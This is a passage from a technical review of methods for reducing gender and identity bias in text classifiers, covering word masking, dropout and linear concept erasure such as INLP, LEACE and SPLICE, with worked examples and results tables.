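Masking alone barely changed the bias score and made the classifier less accurate. The generated texts changed the score more, presumably because harmless examples reduce the skew itself, as the Wikipedia passages did for Dixon and colleagues. Adding masking to the generated texts improved the results slightly further on this dataset and one of two others, but the bias score fell from 0.58 to 0.55 on the third, a mixture of Russian and Ukrainian.

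*Take its Essence, Discard its Dross!* (2024), which compares debiasing methods for toxicity detection, calls masking during training incomplete because the masked words still appear in the texts the classifier later labels.

### When a proxy is also evidence

Masking "husband" reduces an occupation classifier's accuracy only a little, since people in every job have husbands. Masking "software" reduces it more, because the word is one of the best clues that somebody is a software engineer. D-BIAS may still mask it because it is associated with men in BIOS. "Yoga" presents the same problem, as it is associated with women and yoga teacher is one of the 28 occupations.

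The score can't be used to distinguish these cases because it is calculated without the occupation label. For example, a dataset might contain 1,000 biographies of software engineers, 850 of them men, and 1,000 of nurses, 100 of them men. If every engineer's biography contains "software" and no nurse's does, the word and the male pronouns have an nPMI of 0.68, which would put "software" above most thresholds. Yet once the occupation is known, the word doesn't help predict gender, since it appears equally often in the biographies of male and female engineers.

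A better test would calculate the score separately within each occupation. "Software" would score 0 among the engineers, while "husband" would still be associated with women among both engineers and nurses. Words like "obstetrics" would remain difficult. If female physicians work in obstetrics more often than male physicians do, the word is associated with women even among physicians, but it is still good evidence that the person is a physician. The people running the system would have to judge whether the word is a qualification or a stand-in for gender, because no formula can settle whether a classifier should use it.

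The conflict is sharper on WIKI, where a slur that often accompanies "gay" may be a proxy for the group by Panda and colleagues' definition but is also what a toxicity classifier should detect. Panda and colleagues note a related problem with "gay" itself, which some writers use to describe a person and others use as an insult. Their method treats both uses the same way.

A high score also does not show that the classifier relies on a word. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) test for reliance by editing the text. A language model proposes surface patterns that might mislead a classifier, and a statistical test keeps those associated with a label. Another language model then rewrites texts to remove the pattern while preserving their meaning, and the researchers measure how much the classifier's output changes. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the odds of a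 label were ten times as high when one pattern was present, but neither BERT nor RoBERTa relied on that pattern. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns tested, and RoBERTa on six. Panda and colleagues worked only with BERT, so a list of proxies that suits their classifier may not suit another.

Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the method to film reviews labeled positive or negative. The words most associated with the labels easily passed the statistical test. Removing these words while keeping the sentiment changed the classifier's probabilities by less than one percentage point on average, and none of the 13 testable words counted as a shortcut. Such words correlate with the label because they express it, and treating them as a source of bias brought no benefit.

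They then compared ways of finding misleading words in CivilComments, a large collection of online comments with labels for eight identity groups. When they ranked single words by PMI with the label, the top ten were all insults and included no identity term. Their own patterns covered six of the eight groups. They used each list to define balanced groups of examples and retrained the last layer of a BERT classifier on them. The measure is accuracy in the worst of 16 combinations of identity and label:

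| Source of the patterns | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 58.97% | 92.59% |
| Top PMI words | 64.80% | 90.44% |
| PMI words that passed the statistical test | 68.19% | 90.51% |
| Patterns checked by intervention | 71.84% | 90.99% |

This PMI measures association with the toxic label, whereas D-BIAS measures association with identity terms, so the table doesn't evaluate D-BIAS itself, but it illustrates how easily word counts pick out legitimate evidence. The ranking also depends on the training method. When the classifier was trained alongside a small model given only the suspect patterns, the simple PMI words did better than the checked patterns (69.34% against 65.96%). In that comparison, the checked patterns produced fewer errors on harmless comments about each of the eight groups, but more errors on toxic comments about each group. D-BIAS appears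 to make the same trade-off.

D-BIAS misses two kinds of proxy. One is a phrase made up of innocuous words, such as the name of a women's college. The other is a word that people use instead of an identity term and that therefore seldom occurs next to it. Panda and colleagues list both as limitations of their method. They add that removing proxies could do more damage in tasks other than classification, where the lost information may matter more.

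### Switching off parts of the network

In most of machine learning, "dropout" means dropping units in the network rather than words in the text. At each training step, a program sets some of the network's internal values, chosen at random, to zero. Common implementations scale up the remaining values so that the expected total stays the same. With a rate of 20%, a value of 0.8 becomes 0 a fifth of the time and 1.0 otherwise. After training, all units are active. Because any unit may be missing during a training step, the network has to spread what it learns over many units, which makes it less likely to memorise its training examples.

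BERT applies 10% dropout to the hidden activations, which are the values passed from layer to layer, and to the attention weights, which determine how much each word's vector draws on the other words in the text. If dropout removes the link between "nurse" and "she" from some training steps, the model may come to depend on it less. Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020) therefore proposed higher dropout as a debiasing method in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*. This method requires no list of identity terms and could in principle reduce biases that nobody has thought to look for.

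They took the large version of BERT, with 334 million parameters, and continued pre-training it on Wikipedia for 100,000 steps with higher dropout. Of the rates they tried, 15% for attention weights and 20% for activations gave the lowest bias. They then trained the model for three tasks: coreference resolution, rating the similarity of two sentences, and BIOS. For the first two, they measured bias as the correlation between the model's preference for women in an occupation and the share of women in that occupation in US labour statistics. For BIOS, they used the slope of the line relating the TPR gap to the share of women. A slope of 0.29 means that the gap shifts by 2.9 percentage points for every ten-point change in the share of women.

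| | Original BERT | Higher dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference: bias correlation | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Sentence similarity: bias correlation | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| BIOS: slope | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Coreference: F1 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Sentence similarity: agreement with human ratings | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| BIOS: accuracy | 87% | 87% |

The bias in coreference almost disappeared, but F1 fell by five points and the gaps on BIOS did not change. Webster and colleagues suspect errors in the BIOS labels. They also point out that a model with no concept of gender would score zero on the other measures by definition, but not necessarily on BIOS. To recognise male and female surgeons equally well, a model may have to account for differences in how people describe them.

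The training methods suggest a simpler explanation. For coreference, the researchers froze BERT and trained a small network on its output, so any changes dropout had made to BERT remained. For BIOS, they fine-tuned the whole model on a large collection of biographies, which could have retaught it the associations. The similarity task falls in between, since it involved fine-tuning on a much smaller dataset. This matches the evidence that bias from pre-training persists most when adaptation changes the model least.

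The original BERT had no additional pre-training, so the table does not separate the effect of higher dropout from that of more Wikipedia text. The researchers also chose the dropout rates using the same bias measures they report, which tends to exaggerate the benefit.

They repeated the experiment with ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT that its developers had released without dropout. Adding dropout at a rate of 5% reduced the bias correlation for coreference from 0.50 to 0.21 and lowered accuracy by at most one point on any task. The slope on BIOS again stayed the same, at 0.36. In *Measuring Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained NLP Models*, a summary for Google's research blog, Webster (2020) concludes from these results that a setting developers normally choose for accuracy can increase or reduce gender bias without their noticing.

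### Later tests of unit dropout

Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022), in *Debiasing isn't enough!*, applied the same dropout rates to seven models of the BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT families during extra training on news commentary. All three of their upstream measures improved. After fine-tuning, bias generally fell in the sentence similarity task but rose on BIOS and in a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Kaneko and colleagues also measured two of the models every 500 steps during fine-tuning and found that bias increased as training went on, with or without prior debiasing. They suggest that the debiased models had less time to relearn the bias in the similarity task, which has 5,700 training examples, compared with 251,000 for BIOS and 393,000 for the other task.

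Webster and colleagues had also seen bias return during fine-tuning, but to a lower level than in the original BERT. They tracked it only on the similarity task, where Kaneko and colleagues also found an improvement. The two groups therefore disagree less about the data than about how far to generalise from it.

Even the upstream benefit is unreliable. Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, tested higher dropout for race and religion as well as gender. They used three upstream measures. SEAT is a version of WEAT for whole sentences, and its ideal value is zero. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs measure how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to an alternative, with an ideal of 50%. For the smaller BERT, the scores before and after were:

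| Measure | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAT | 0.620 → 0.765 | 0.620 → 0.554 | 0.492 → 0.377 |
| StereoSet | 60.28% → 60.66% | 57.03% → 57.07% | 59.70% → 59.13% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 57.25% → 55.34% | 62.33% → 59.03% | 62.86% → 55.24% |

Webster and colleagues had set out to reduce gender bias, but two of the three measures of it got slightly or clearly worse. The largest improvement was for religion on CrowS-Pairs, which has 105 sentence pairs in that category, so the model changed its preference on a net total of eight. In GPT-2, a text-generating model, the average SEAT score for gender rose from 0.113 to 0.476, although the original model had shown no statistically significant bias.

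Dropout also made GPT-2 worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, rose from 30.2 to 37.4. BERT's average score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, fell from 77.7 to 76.3 after fine-tuning, the biggest drop among the four methods tested there. GPT-2's GLUE average barely changed.

Averages of this kind can hide losses where they matter most. In *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models*, Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2023) applied higher dropout during fine-tuning and scored the nine GLUE tasks separately for examples with female, male and occupational words. On every task, scores changed less favourably for examples with female words than for all examples together, with mean changes of −0.59 and −0.33 points respectively. These differences are small, and the paper does not report variation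 between runs, but their direction is consistent. A developer who checks only overall accuracy may miss that a debiasing method has made the model worse at handling sentences about women.

More recent work gives developers a reason to avoid dropout in pre-training altogether. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, trained BERT and two text-generating models with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters from scratch, with and without dropout. They trained each model on its text only once, as is now common for large models. The versions without dropout predicted text better, made better grammatical judgements and answered more questions correctly after fine-tuning. Using dropout for just the first 35% of training also worsened performance. Dropout is meant to prevent memorisation, but a model trained on each text once has little opportunity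 to memorise it.

These experiments did not measure social bias, so they do not refute the advice of Webster and colleagues to keep dropout in pre-training. But the model trained without dropout was better, so following that advice means accepting a worse model. The results also do not apply to fine-tuning, where models go through a small dataset several times and where Liu, Bauer and Manning kept dropout on.

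A more targeted approach is to find and switch off only the parts of a network responsible for a bias. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) tests this in two large language models on attention heads, which each calculate one set of attention weights. In all seven comparisons the researchers could evaluate, switching off selected heads changed more answers from fair to unfair than from unfair to fair. Unfairness seemed to fall in one comparison, but there the model had stopped producing usable answers 31% of the time.

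## Erasing a concept from the representation with linear maps

Concept erasure changes the input to a network's last layer, whereas masking and dropout change how the network learns. The biography still contains "she", and BERT still turns it into a vector *x* of 768 numbers. A fixed formula then removes the part of *x* that reveals gender, and the last layer classifies the result. In the methods below, the formula is a linear map, which multiplies *x* by a matrix *P* and in some cases adds a constant vector. A program uses biographies labelled with gender to find the directions to remove, so nobody has to list identity terms or proxy words.

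### Guardedness

Ravfogel and colleagues consider erasure successful if no probe in a given class predicts the attribute from the vectors better than always guessing its most common value. They then call the vectors guarded for that attribute with respect to that class. The vectors are linearly guarded if the class consists of all linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of a vector's numbers with a threshold.

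Considering only linear probes keeps the mathematics simple and suits a classifier whose last layer is linear, but nonlinear probes can often still recover gender from vectors where linear probes cannot. *KINDER* (2026) proposes an erasure method that compares representations with group prototypes, and aims to define erasure by the cleaned vectors themselves rather than by whether a chosen family of probes fails.

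*LEACE* (2023), which introduced the erasure method of that name, defines linear guardedness by training loss instead of accuracy. No linear predictor may have a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, and this must hold for every convex loss function, including the cross-entropy used to train most classifiers. A representation can satisfy the accuracy definition but fail this one. Suppose that 90% of the biographies are about men, and that the probability that a biography is about a woman is either 5% or 15%, depending on one number in its vector. "Man" is still the best guess for every biography, so no probe gains accuracy by using that number, but a probe that outputs probabilities can use it to get a lower loss.

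### INLP: project and repeat

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method of *Null It Out*, starts by training a linear probe to predict gender. The probe has a weight vector *w* and gives each representation the score *w*·*x*. INLP then subtracts from every representation the part that lies along *w*:

*x*′ = *x* − (*w*·*x* / *w*·*w*) *w*

The score *w*·*x*′ is now zero for every biography, so this probe is useless. The set of vectors with a score of zero is called the nullspace of *w*, which gives the method its name.

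A new probe trained on the projected vectors can usually still predict gender, because other directions also carry information about it. INLP therefore projects away the new probe's direction too, and repeats until no linear probe does better than guessing. Each round removes one dimension, and each new direction is at right angles to the earlier ones, so the combined result is a single projection *P*.

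Ravfogel and colleagues first tried INLP on static word vectors, where a linear probe could separate male-leaning from female-leaning words perfectly. After 35 rounds, the probe's accuracy was 49.3%. Ten rounds lowered it to 54.4%, while removing ten hand-picked directions, such as the difference between the vectors for "woman" and "man", lowered it only to 80.7%. For biographies represented by BERT, they used 300 rounds and concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions.

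### R-LACE: a game with a fixed number of directions

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, reached the opposite conclusion. Their method, R-LACE, fixes the number *k* of directions to remove in advance and searches for the projection that does most damage to the best possible probe. They write this as a minimax game:

min over θ, max over *P*: Σ ℓ(*z*ₙ, θᵀ*Px*ₙ)

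Here *z*ₙ is the gender in biography *n*, θ contains the probe's weights, and ℓ is its loss. In this game, θ is chosen to lower the loss and *P* to raise it. *P* must be an orthogonal projection that removes *k* directions.

This constraint makes the game hard to solve by small steps, because the average of two projections is generally not a projection. R-LACE therefore allows all such averages as well. They form a convex set called the Fantope, which consists of the symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and add up to the number of dimensions kept. The algorithm then alternates between three steps:

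1. Hold *P* fixed and adjust θ slightly to lower the loss.
2. Hold θ fixed and adjust *P* slightly to raise the loss.
3. Replace *P* with the nearest matrix in the Fantope.

On the same static word vectors, R-LACE reduced the probe's accuracy to about 50% by removing one direction, whereas INLP had not reached that level after removing 20.

Part of the explanation comes from a simpler version of the game, in which the probe is a linear regression. The exact solution to this game is to remove one direction, *X*ᵀ*z*, which is the covariance between the representations and gender. The first round of INLP instead removes (*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*z*, the weights of the best regression. These two directions usually differ, so INLP leaves some of the covariance and needs further rounds to remove it.

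### Equal means

For two groups, the covariance direction is the difference between the groups' mean vectors. *LEACE* proves that representations are linearly guarded exactly when every group has the same mean vector.

One half of the proof shows that if all groups have the same mean vector μ, no linear predictor can beat the best constant one. A linear predictor outputs *b* + *Ax* for some vector *b* and matrix *A*, so its average prediction for every group is *b* + *A*μ. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex loss over a group is at least the loss at the group's average prediction. The predictor's expected loss is therefore at least the loss from predicting *b* + *A*μ for everybody, which is a constant prediction.

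The other half starts from guardedness and uses only the cross-entropy loss. The best constant prediction gives each group *i* a probability equal to its share *p*ᵢ of the data. If no linear predictor does better, a small change to the weights in *A* cannot lower the loss, so the slope of the loss must be zero. For the weights that produce group *i*'s score, the slope is

*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)(E[*X* | other groups] − E[*X* | group *i*])

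Since *p*ᵢ lies strictly between 0 and 1, the slope is zero only if the mean of group *i* equals the mean of everyone else. This holds for every group, so all the means are equal.

By the theorem, a linear map *P* guards the attribute if and only if it sends every difference between group means to zero. Two groups have one such difference, so removing one direction is always enough, and *k* groups require removing at most *k* − 1 directions.

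A linear boundary can still be accurate when a representation is guarded in this sense. Suppose one number in the representation is −1 for two thirds of the men and 2 for the rest, while for women it is 1 for two thirds and −2 for the rest. Both means are zero, so ordinary training learns nothing from this number. Yet the rule "negative means man" is right two thirds of the time. For the same reason, equal average scores do not guarantee that equal shares of men and women score above a threshold.

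### Mean projection and spectral removal

The theorem suggests a short algorithm, which two teams had already found in other ways. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) calculate the mean vector of each group and project away the difference between the two means. On static word vectors, this mean projection reduced a linear probe's accuracy to 50.6% in one step, while INLP needed 14 rounds to reach 50.5%.

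Haghighatkhah and colleagues attribute INLP's inefficiency to the probe it used on these vectors, a support vector machine. Such a probe places its boundary in the widest gap between two groups, so the points near the edges determine its direction and most others have no influence. Mean projection uses every point, but a few extreme ones can pull a mean away from the bulk of its group, as in the example with −1 and 2. They also propose a version based on a many-dimensional median, with a guarantee about how many errors any linear classifier must make afterwards, but it takes too long to compute for vectors with hundreds of dimensions.

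*Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) introduces spectral attribute removal (SAL). SAL computes the matrix of covariances between the numbers in the representation and the group labels, then uses a singular value decomposition to sort the directions by how strongly they vary together with the labels. It deletes the top *k* directions. With two groups and centred data, SAL is the same as mean projection.

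In their experiment on word vectors, however, removing one direction did not change the probe's accuracy, and removing two lowered it to 50.2%. This is probably because the data were not centred. The strongest direction can then reflect the average of all the vectors instead of the difference between the groups.

SAL took 0.35 seconds to find its projection for biographies encoded by BERT, while INLP took 35 minutes. SAL also needs fewer group labels. In a test on tweet sentiment, Shao and colleagues had 100,000 training tweets but used dialect labels for only 5,000 of them to fit the erasure. Sentiment accuracy stayed between 71% and 76% with SAL but fell to between 57% and 59% with INLP (chance is 50%).

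### LEACE: the smallest change that equalises the means

Many linear maps equalise the group means, including one that turns every representation into zeros. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the representations least, measured by the average squared distance between old and new vectors. Its formula is

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *Q*⁺ Π *Q* (*x* − μ)

where μ is the mean of all representations. *Q* is the whitening matrix, the inverse square root of their covariance matrix, and *Q*⁺ reverses it. Π is the orthogonal projection onto the directions that covary with the group labels after whitening.

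The formula, read from right to left, first subtracts the mean from *x* and whitens the result, so that all directions are uncorrelated and have the same variance. It then isolates the part of the whitened vector that covaries with gender, converts that part back to the original coordinates, and subtracts it from *x*.

Earlier methods used orthogonal projections, which move each vector to the nearest point of a given line, plane or higher-dimensional space. Guardedness only requires *P* to send the difference in means to zero, and other maps that do this can change the vectors less on average. *LEACE* illustrates this with two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂ = *x*₁ + *z*, where *x*₁ and the group label *z* are independent and each is −1 or +1 with equal probability. All the information about the group is in *x*₂, so the best orthogonal projection sets *x*₂ to zero, with an average squared change of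 2. LEACE replaces *x*₂ with *x*₁, which keeps the part of *x*₂ that is independent of the group and halves the average squared change.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose that each biography's representation has just two numbers, and that men and women are equally common. The men's mean is (2, 1) and the women's is (−2, −1). Within each group, the numbers are normally distributed and independent, with a variance of 4 for the first and 1 for the second. Adding the variation between the groups gives the overall covariance matrix

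Σ = [8 2; 2 2]

with a semicolon separating the rows. The total variance is 8 + 2 = 10.

The best linear gender probe is *x*₁ + 2*x*₂, which is right 92% of the time. It gives more weight to the second number because that number is less noisy. INLP projects away the probe's direction, (1, 2), which moves the men's mean to (1.2, −0.6) and the women's to (−1.2, 0.6). Because the means still differ, a new probe is right 77% of the time. A second round removes the only remaining direction and leaves every biography at (0, 0).

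Mean projection removes the direction (2, 1) instead:

*P* = [0.2 −0.4; −0.4 0.8]

Both means go to (0, 0) at once. With two groups and an overall mean of zero, the LEACE formula simplifies to

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *m* (*a*·*x*) / (*a*·*m*), with *a* = Σ⁻¹*m*

where *m* = (2, 1). Here *a* is proportional to (1, 2), the direction of the probe, which gives

*P* = [0.5 −1; −0.25 0.5]

This matrix also sends (2, 1) to (0, 0). It is a projection, because applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once, but it is not an orthogonal projection, because it is not symmetric. LEACE moves each point parallel to the line between the group means, and the point's probe score determines how far.

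| Method | New position of (4, 0) | Average squared change | Best linear gender probe afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | (3.2, −1.6) | 4.8 | 77% |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 10 | 50% |
| Mean projection | (0.8, −1.6) | 8.4 | 50% |
| LEACE | (2, −1) | 7.5 | 50% |

LEACE and mean projection give the same result when the difference in means lies along a principal axis of the data, as it would if both numbers had the same variance within each group. Otherwise LEACE makes a smaller change on average, but it changes some points more. For example, it moves (0, 2) to (−2, 1), which is further than mean projection moves it, and lengthens the vector. An orthogonal projection never lengthens a centred vector. In experiments that applied LEACE to every layer of a large language model in turn, this lengthening sometimes made the vectors grow without limit, so the developers mixed in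 some of the orthogonal projection when necessary.

### What erasure costs

Ravfogel and colleagues used BIOS to compare R-LACE and INLP on two versions of BERT, one frozen after pre-training and one fine-tuned to predict occupations. They first compressed BERT's representations from 768 dimensions to 300, so removing 100 directions eliminates a third of them. Always guessing the more common gender would be correct 53.5% of the time.

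| Erasure | Frozen: gender probe | Frozen: occupation | Fine-tuned: gender probe | Fine-tuned: occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 79.1% | 96.9% | 85.1% |
| R-LACE, 1 direction | 52.5% | 78.9% | 54.6% | 85.1% |
| INLP, 1 direction | 99.0% | 79.1% | 93.5% | 85.1% |
| INLP, 100 directions | 53.2% | 71.9% | 53.0% | 85.0% |

In the frozen model, removing the extra directions with INLP lowered accuracy by seven percentage points. The number of directions explains only part of this drop, because R-LACE still had an accuracy of 77.3% after removing 100 directions. In the fine-tuned model, even INLP barely reduced accuracy. Fine-tuning probably concentrates the information about occupations in relatively few directions, so removing many others doesn't affect it.

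The same comparison included adversarial training, which is meant to keep gender out of the representation as the network learns. It worked far less well than erasing one direction after training. The adversaries ended up predicting gender at close to chance accuracy, but a newly trained probe recovered it more than 99% of the time.

LEACE also removes a single direction for gender. On frozen BERT, it reduced gender probes to chance accuracy about 100 times as fast as R-LACE. LEACE and INLP differ more in how many dimensions they remove when the attribute has more values. To erase 18 parts of speech from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, the most the theorem requires, while INLP removed 360 and still left some of the information behind.

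On static word vectors, 35 rounds of INLP raised the correlation between the vectors' similarities and human judgements of word similarity from 0.373 to 0.489. Haghighatkhah and colleagues tested whether this was because gender had been distorting the similarities by following one mean projection with 34 projections in random directions. The correlation rose to 0.478 on average, so the improvement came from having fewer dimensions and had little to do with gender. INLP also disturbed the vectors more than mean projection did. It replaced 43 of the 120 nearest neighbours of 40 random words (three per word), while mean projection replaced eight.

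### Adding erasure to a classifier

To use erasure in a fine-tuned classifier, Ravfogel and colleagues first train the network on its task as usual. They then freeze everything below the last layer, run the training biographies through it, and fit the erasure map *P* to the resulting vectors and their gender labels. Finally, they train a new last layer on the erased vectors. If enc(*t*) is the frozen network's representation of a text *t*, the classifier changes from

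*W* enc(*t*) to *W*′ *P* enc(*t*)

Gender labels are needed only to fit *P*, so the finished classifier can process a new biography without a gender label. It is also no slower than before, because an engineer can multiply *W*′ and *P* in advance and store the product as an ordinary last layer.

Keeping the old last layer would take less compute than retraining it, but its weights may rely on directions that erasure has removed. Shao and colleagues applied erasure at different strengths, from none to full, without retraining. Occupation accuracy fell with both SAL and INLP, but much more sharply with INLP once the strength passed 40%. LEACE seems to need retraining less. On frozen BERT, occupation accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3% after erasure. Refitting the last layer raised it to 78.1% but also undid much of the improvement in the TPR gap.

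The predictions of a linear last layer can reveal the erased attribute. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) proves that, under certain assumptions, this cannot happen when the classifier has two labels, but with more labels the predictions can leak a great deal. BIOS has 28 occupations, so someone who sees the predictions may be able to infer gender from them even when no linear probe can infer it from the representations.

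Guardedness is also a property of a whole dataset and may not hold within each occupation. Even if men and women have the same mean over all biographies, male and female nurses may have different means, and a classifier can treat those nurses differently. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore refine INLP for BIOS by training the gender probe in each round only on biographies from one randomly chosen occupation. Haghighatkhah and colleagues adapt mean projection similarly, calculating a separate difference in means for each of the 28 occupations. This takes up to 28 directions, whereas mean projection over the whole dataset takes only one.

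The two targets can conflict. A feature that is 1 for every nurse and 0 for every surgeon carries no information about gender within either occupation. But if 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses, its overall mean is 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men. Any method that equalises the overall means has to remove this difference, even though the feature is exactly what the classifier needs to predict occupation.

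### Protecting the task while erasing

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, try to limit this damage. Their method, SPLICE, adds a second condition to LEACE. If Σ*xz* contains the covariances between the representation and gender, and Σ*xy* those between the representation and the task labels, the map must satisfy

*P* Σ*xz* = 0 and *P* Σ*xy* = Σ*xy*

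The first condition guarantees linear guardedness. The second leaves the directions that covary with the task unchanged. Among all the maps that meet both, SPLICE chooses the one that changes the representations least:

*P* = *Q*⁺ *V* (*U*ᵀ*V*)⁻¹ *U*ᵀ *Q*

*Q* is again the whitening matrix. The columns of *U* span the whitened directions that do not covary with gender. The columns of *V* span the whitened task directions and the directions unrelated to either gender or the task.

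In the two-dimensional example, suppose that the task labels covary only with the first number, so the protected direction is (1, 0). SPLICE then uses *P* = [1 −2; 0 0], which sends (2, 1) to (0, 0) and leaves (1, 0) unchanged, whereas LEACE would move (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.25). Protecting the task raises the average squared change from 7.5 to 10. If gender and the task covary with the same direction, as with the nurses and surgeons, no map can meet both conditions.

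Holstege and colleagues also prove that the choice between these methods often makes no difference. If two projections remove the same directions and the last layer is then retrained without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), the resulting classifiers make identical predictions. In the example, each biography's position after mean projection, LEACE or SPLICE depends only on the value of *x*₁ − 2*x*₂. The methods place the biographies on different lines, but a new last layer can compensate by rescaling its weights. The simplest method is therefore about as good as the most refined when the last layer is retrained after erasure, as it usually is. INLP is the exception, because it removes other directions as well.

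The methods do differ when the last layer stays fixed or when its retraining penalizes large weights. Holstege and colleagues tested the second case by fine-tuning BERT to distinguish professors from other people in BIOS. They varied the strength of the link between gender and being a professor in the training sets and used a test set with no such link. As the training link grew stronger, SPLICE kept more accuracy than LEACE and SAL, both overall and for the worst-classified combination of gender and occupation. Erasing the language of toxic comments in English, German and French gave a similar result.

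For the first case, they edited the last layer's input in Llama models, which would be expensive to retrain. They gave the models unfinished sentences such as "the plumber wanted that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. Each occupation had a stereotype score, high for "plumber" and low for "nurse", and a factual score, high for "waiter" and low for "waitress". They aimed to erase the influence of the stereotype score and preserve that of the factual score. The table shows the factor by which a one-unit rise in each score multiplies the odds of "he", so 1 means no influence.

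| Erasure | Llama 2 7B: stereotype | Llama 2 7B: factual | Llama 3 8B: stereotype | Llama 3 8B: factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 15.71 | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| SAL | 0.80 | 5.90 | 0.87 | 3.50 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 | 0.82 | 13.43 |

All three methods removed the stereotype's influence and slightly reversed it. SPLICE left the factual influence highest, but that influence still changed, rising by half in Llama 2 and falling by almost a third in Llama 3. Keeping the covariance with a label fixed evidently does not stop the model's use of that information from changing. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of when protecting the covariance should improve performance, and that the method sometimes fails when applied to a model's middle layers.

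## Why erasing gender need not close the gap in errors

Linear erasure hides gender from probes about equally well in frozen and fine-tuned models, but it narrows the gap in errors much more in frozen ones. In Ravfogel and colleagues' 2022 experiments on BIOS, removing one direction with R-LACE lowered the root mean square TPR gap from 0.145 to 0.109 in a frozen BERT. In a BERT fine-tuned to predict occupations, it cut a gender probe's accuracy from 97% to 55%, close to chance, but only lowered the gap from 0.123 to 0.117.

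The table gives the gap for each treatment and its correlation with the share of women in an occupation.

| Treatment | Frozen: gap | Frozen: correlation | Fine-tuned: gap | Fine-tuned: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.145 | 0.813 | 0.123 | 0.810 |
| R-LACE, 1 direction | 0.109 | 0.680 | 0.117 | 0.794 |
| R-LACE, 100 directions | 0.102 | 0.615 | 0.115 | 0.792 |
| INLP, 1 direction | 0.137 | 0.816 | 0.122 | 0.808 |
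| INLP, 100 directions | 0.099 | 0.604 | 0.113 | 0.797 |
| Adversarial training, linear adversary | – | – | 0.124 | 0.827 |
| Adversarial training, nonlinear adversary | – | – | 0.128 | 0.840 |

Erasure removed 25% to 32% of the gap in the frozen model, except with a single round of INLP, which left gender almost fully recoverable. In the fine-tuned model, it removed at most 8%. The fine-tuned gap also varied by about 0.01 between the five runs, as much as the largest improvement. The improvement could still be small but consistent, because each run compares a model with an edited version of itself. The paper doesn't report the change within each run, which would show whether it was consistent.

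The gap can also shrink without any erasure while leakage stays high. Fine-tuning alone lowered the gap from 0.145 to 0.123, while the gender probe's accuracy fell only from 99.3% to 96.9%. Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that the connection between leakage and the gap is "not clear cut".

Adversarial training reduced neither, and left the gap slightly larger than ordinary fine-tuning did. This may be a failure of this set-up, because adversarial training narrowed the gap on BIOS when Jin and colleagues applied it to RoBERTa.

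### Larger effects in frozen models

The best-known results for erasure on BIOS come from frozen models. In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced INLP, which lowered the gap for frozen BERT from 0.184 to 0.095 and the correlation from 0.883 to 0.470. Accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. With averaged word vectors, the gap fell from 0.184 to 0.089 and accuracy also fell by about five points. With a classifier that used only word counts, the gap fell from 0.203 to 0.124 and accuracy rose from 78.2% to 80.1%.

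The gap for BERT fell by 48% in the 2020 experiment and by 32% with INLP in the 2022 experiment, but it ended at nearly the same size in both (0.095 and 0.099). Most of the difference in the percentages comes from the larger starting gap in 2020. The experiments also removed different numbers of directions, 300 in 2020 and 100 in 2022, and chose them differently. In 2020, the researchers fitted each gender probe to biographies from a single occupation, a restriction that the 2022 paper does not mention.

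*LEACE* reports an even larger drop in the gap on frozen BERT, from 0.198 to 0.084, and a fall in the correlation from 0.867 to 0.392. But the gap rose to 0.158 when the researchers refitted the last layer to the erased representations.

That leaves a 20% reduction, close to the 25% that R-LACE achieved by removing one direction and retraining the last layer. The similarity is unsurprising, because Holstege and colleagues proved that erasure methods that remove the same directions give the same predictions after unregularised retraining. LEACE's apparent advantage over R-LACE on BIOS therefore probably has more to do with the last layer than with the erasure formula.

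The reason retraining restores the gap is less certain. The old weights may have relied partly on the gender direction, so deleting it moved the scores of men and women closer together. New weights trained on the same labels would then rely more on other features that distinguish the occupations, including some that differ between, say, male and female surgeons. Ravfogel and colleagues retrained the last layer in all their 2022 erasure experiments, so their results don't show how a fine-tuned BERT would behave with its old last layer.

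### Equal prediction rates and equal error rates

Part of the problem is that erasure and the TPR gap correspond to different ideas of fairness. Suppose 90 of 1,000 women and 10 of 1,000 men are nurses. A perfect classifier finds all 100 nurses, so its TPR gap is zero. But it labels 9% of the women and 1% of the men as nurses, which violates statistical parity.

Now suppose that the classifier must label 50 people from each group as nurses. Even if it chooses as well as possible, it finds only 50 of the 90 women who are nurses, or 56%. It finds all 10 men who are nurses but wrongly labels 40 other men as nurses. Enforcing parity creates a TPR gap of 44 percentage points where there was none.

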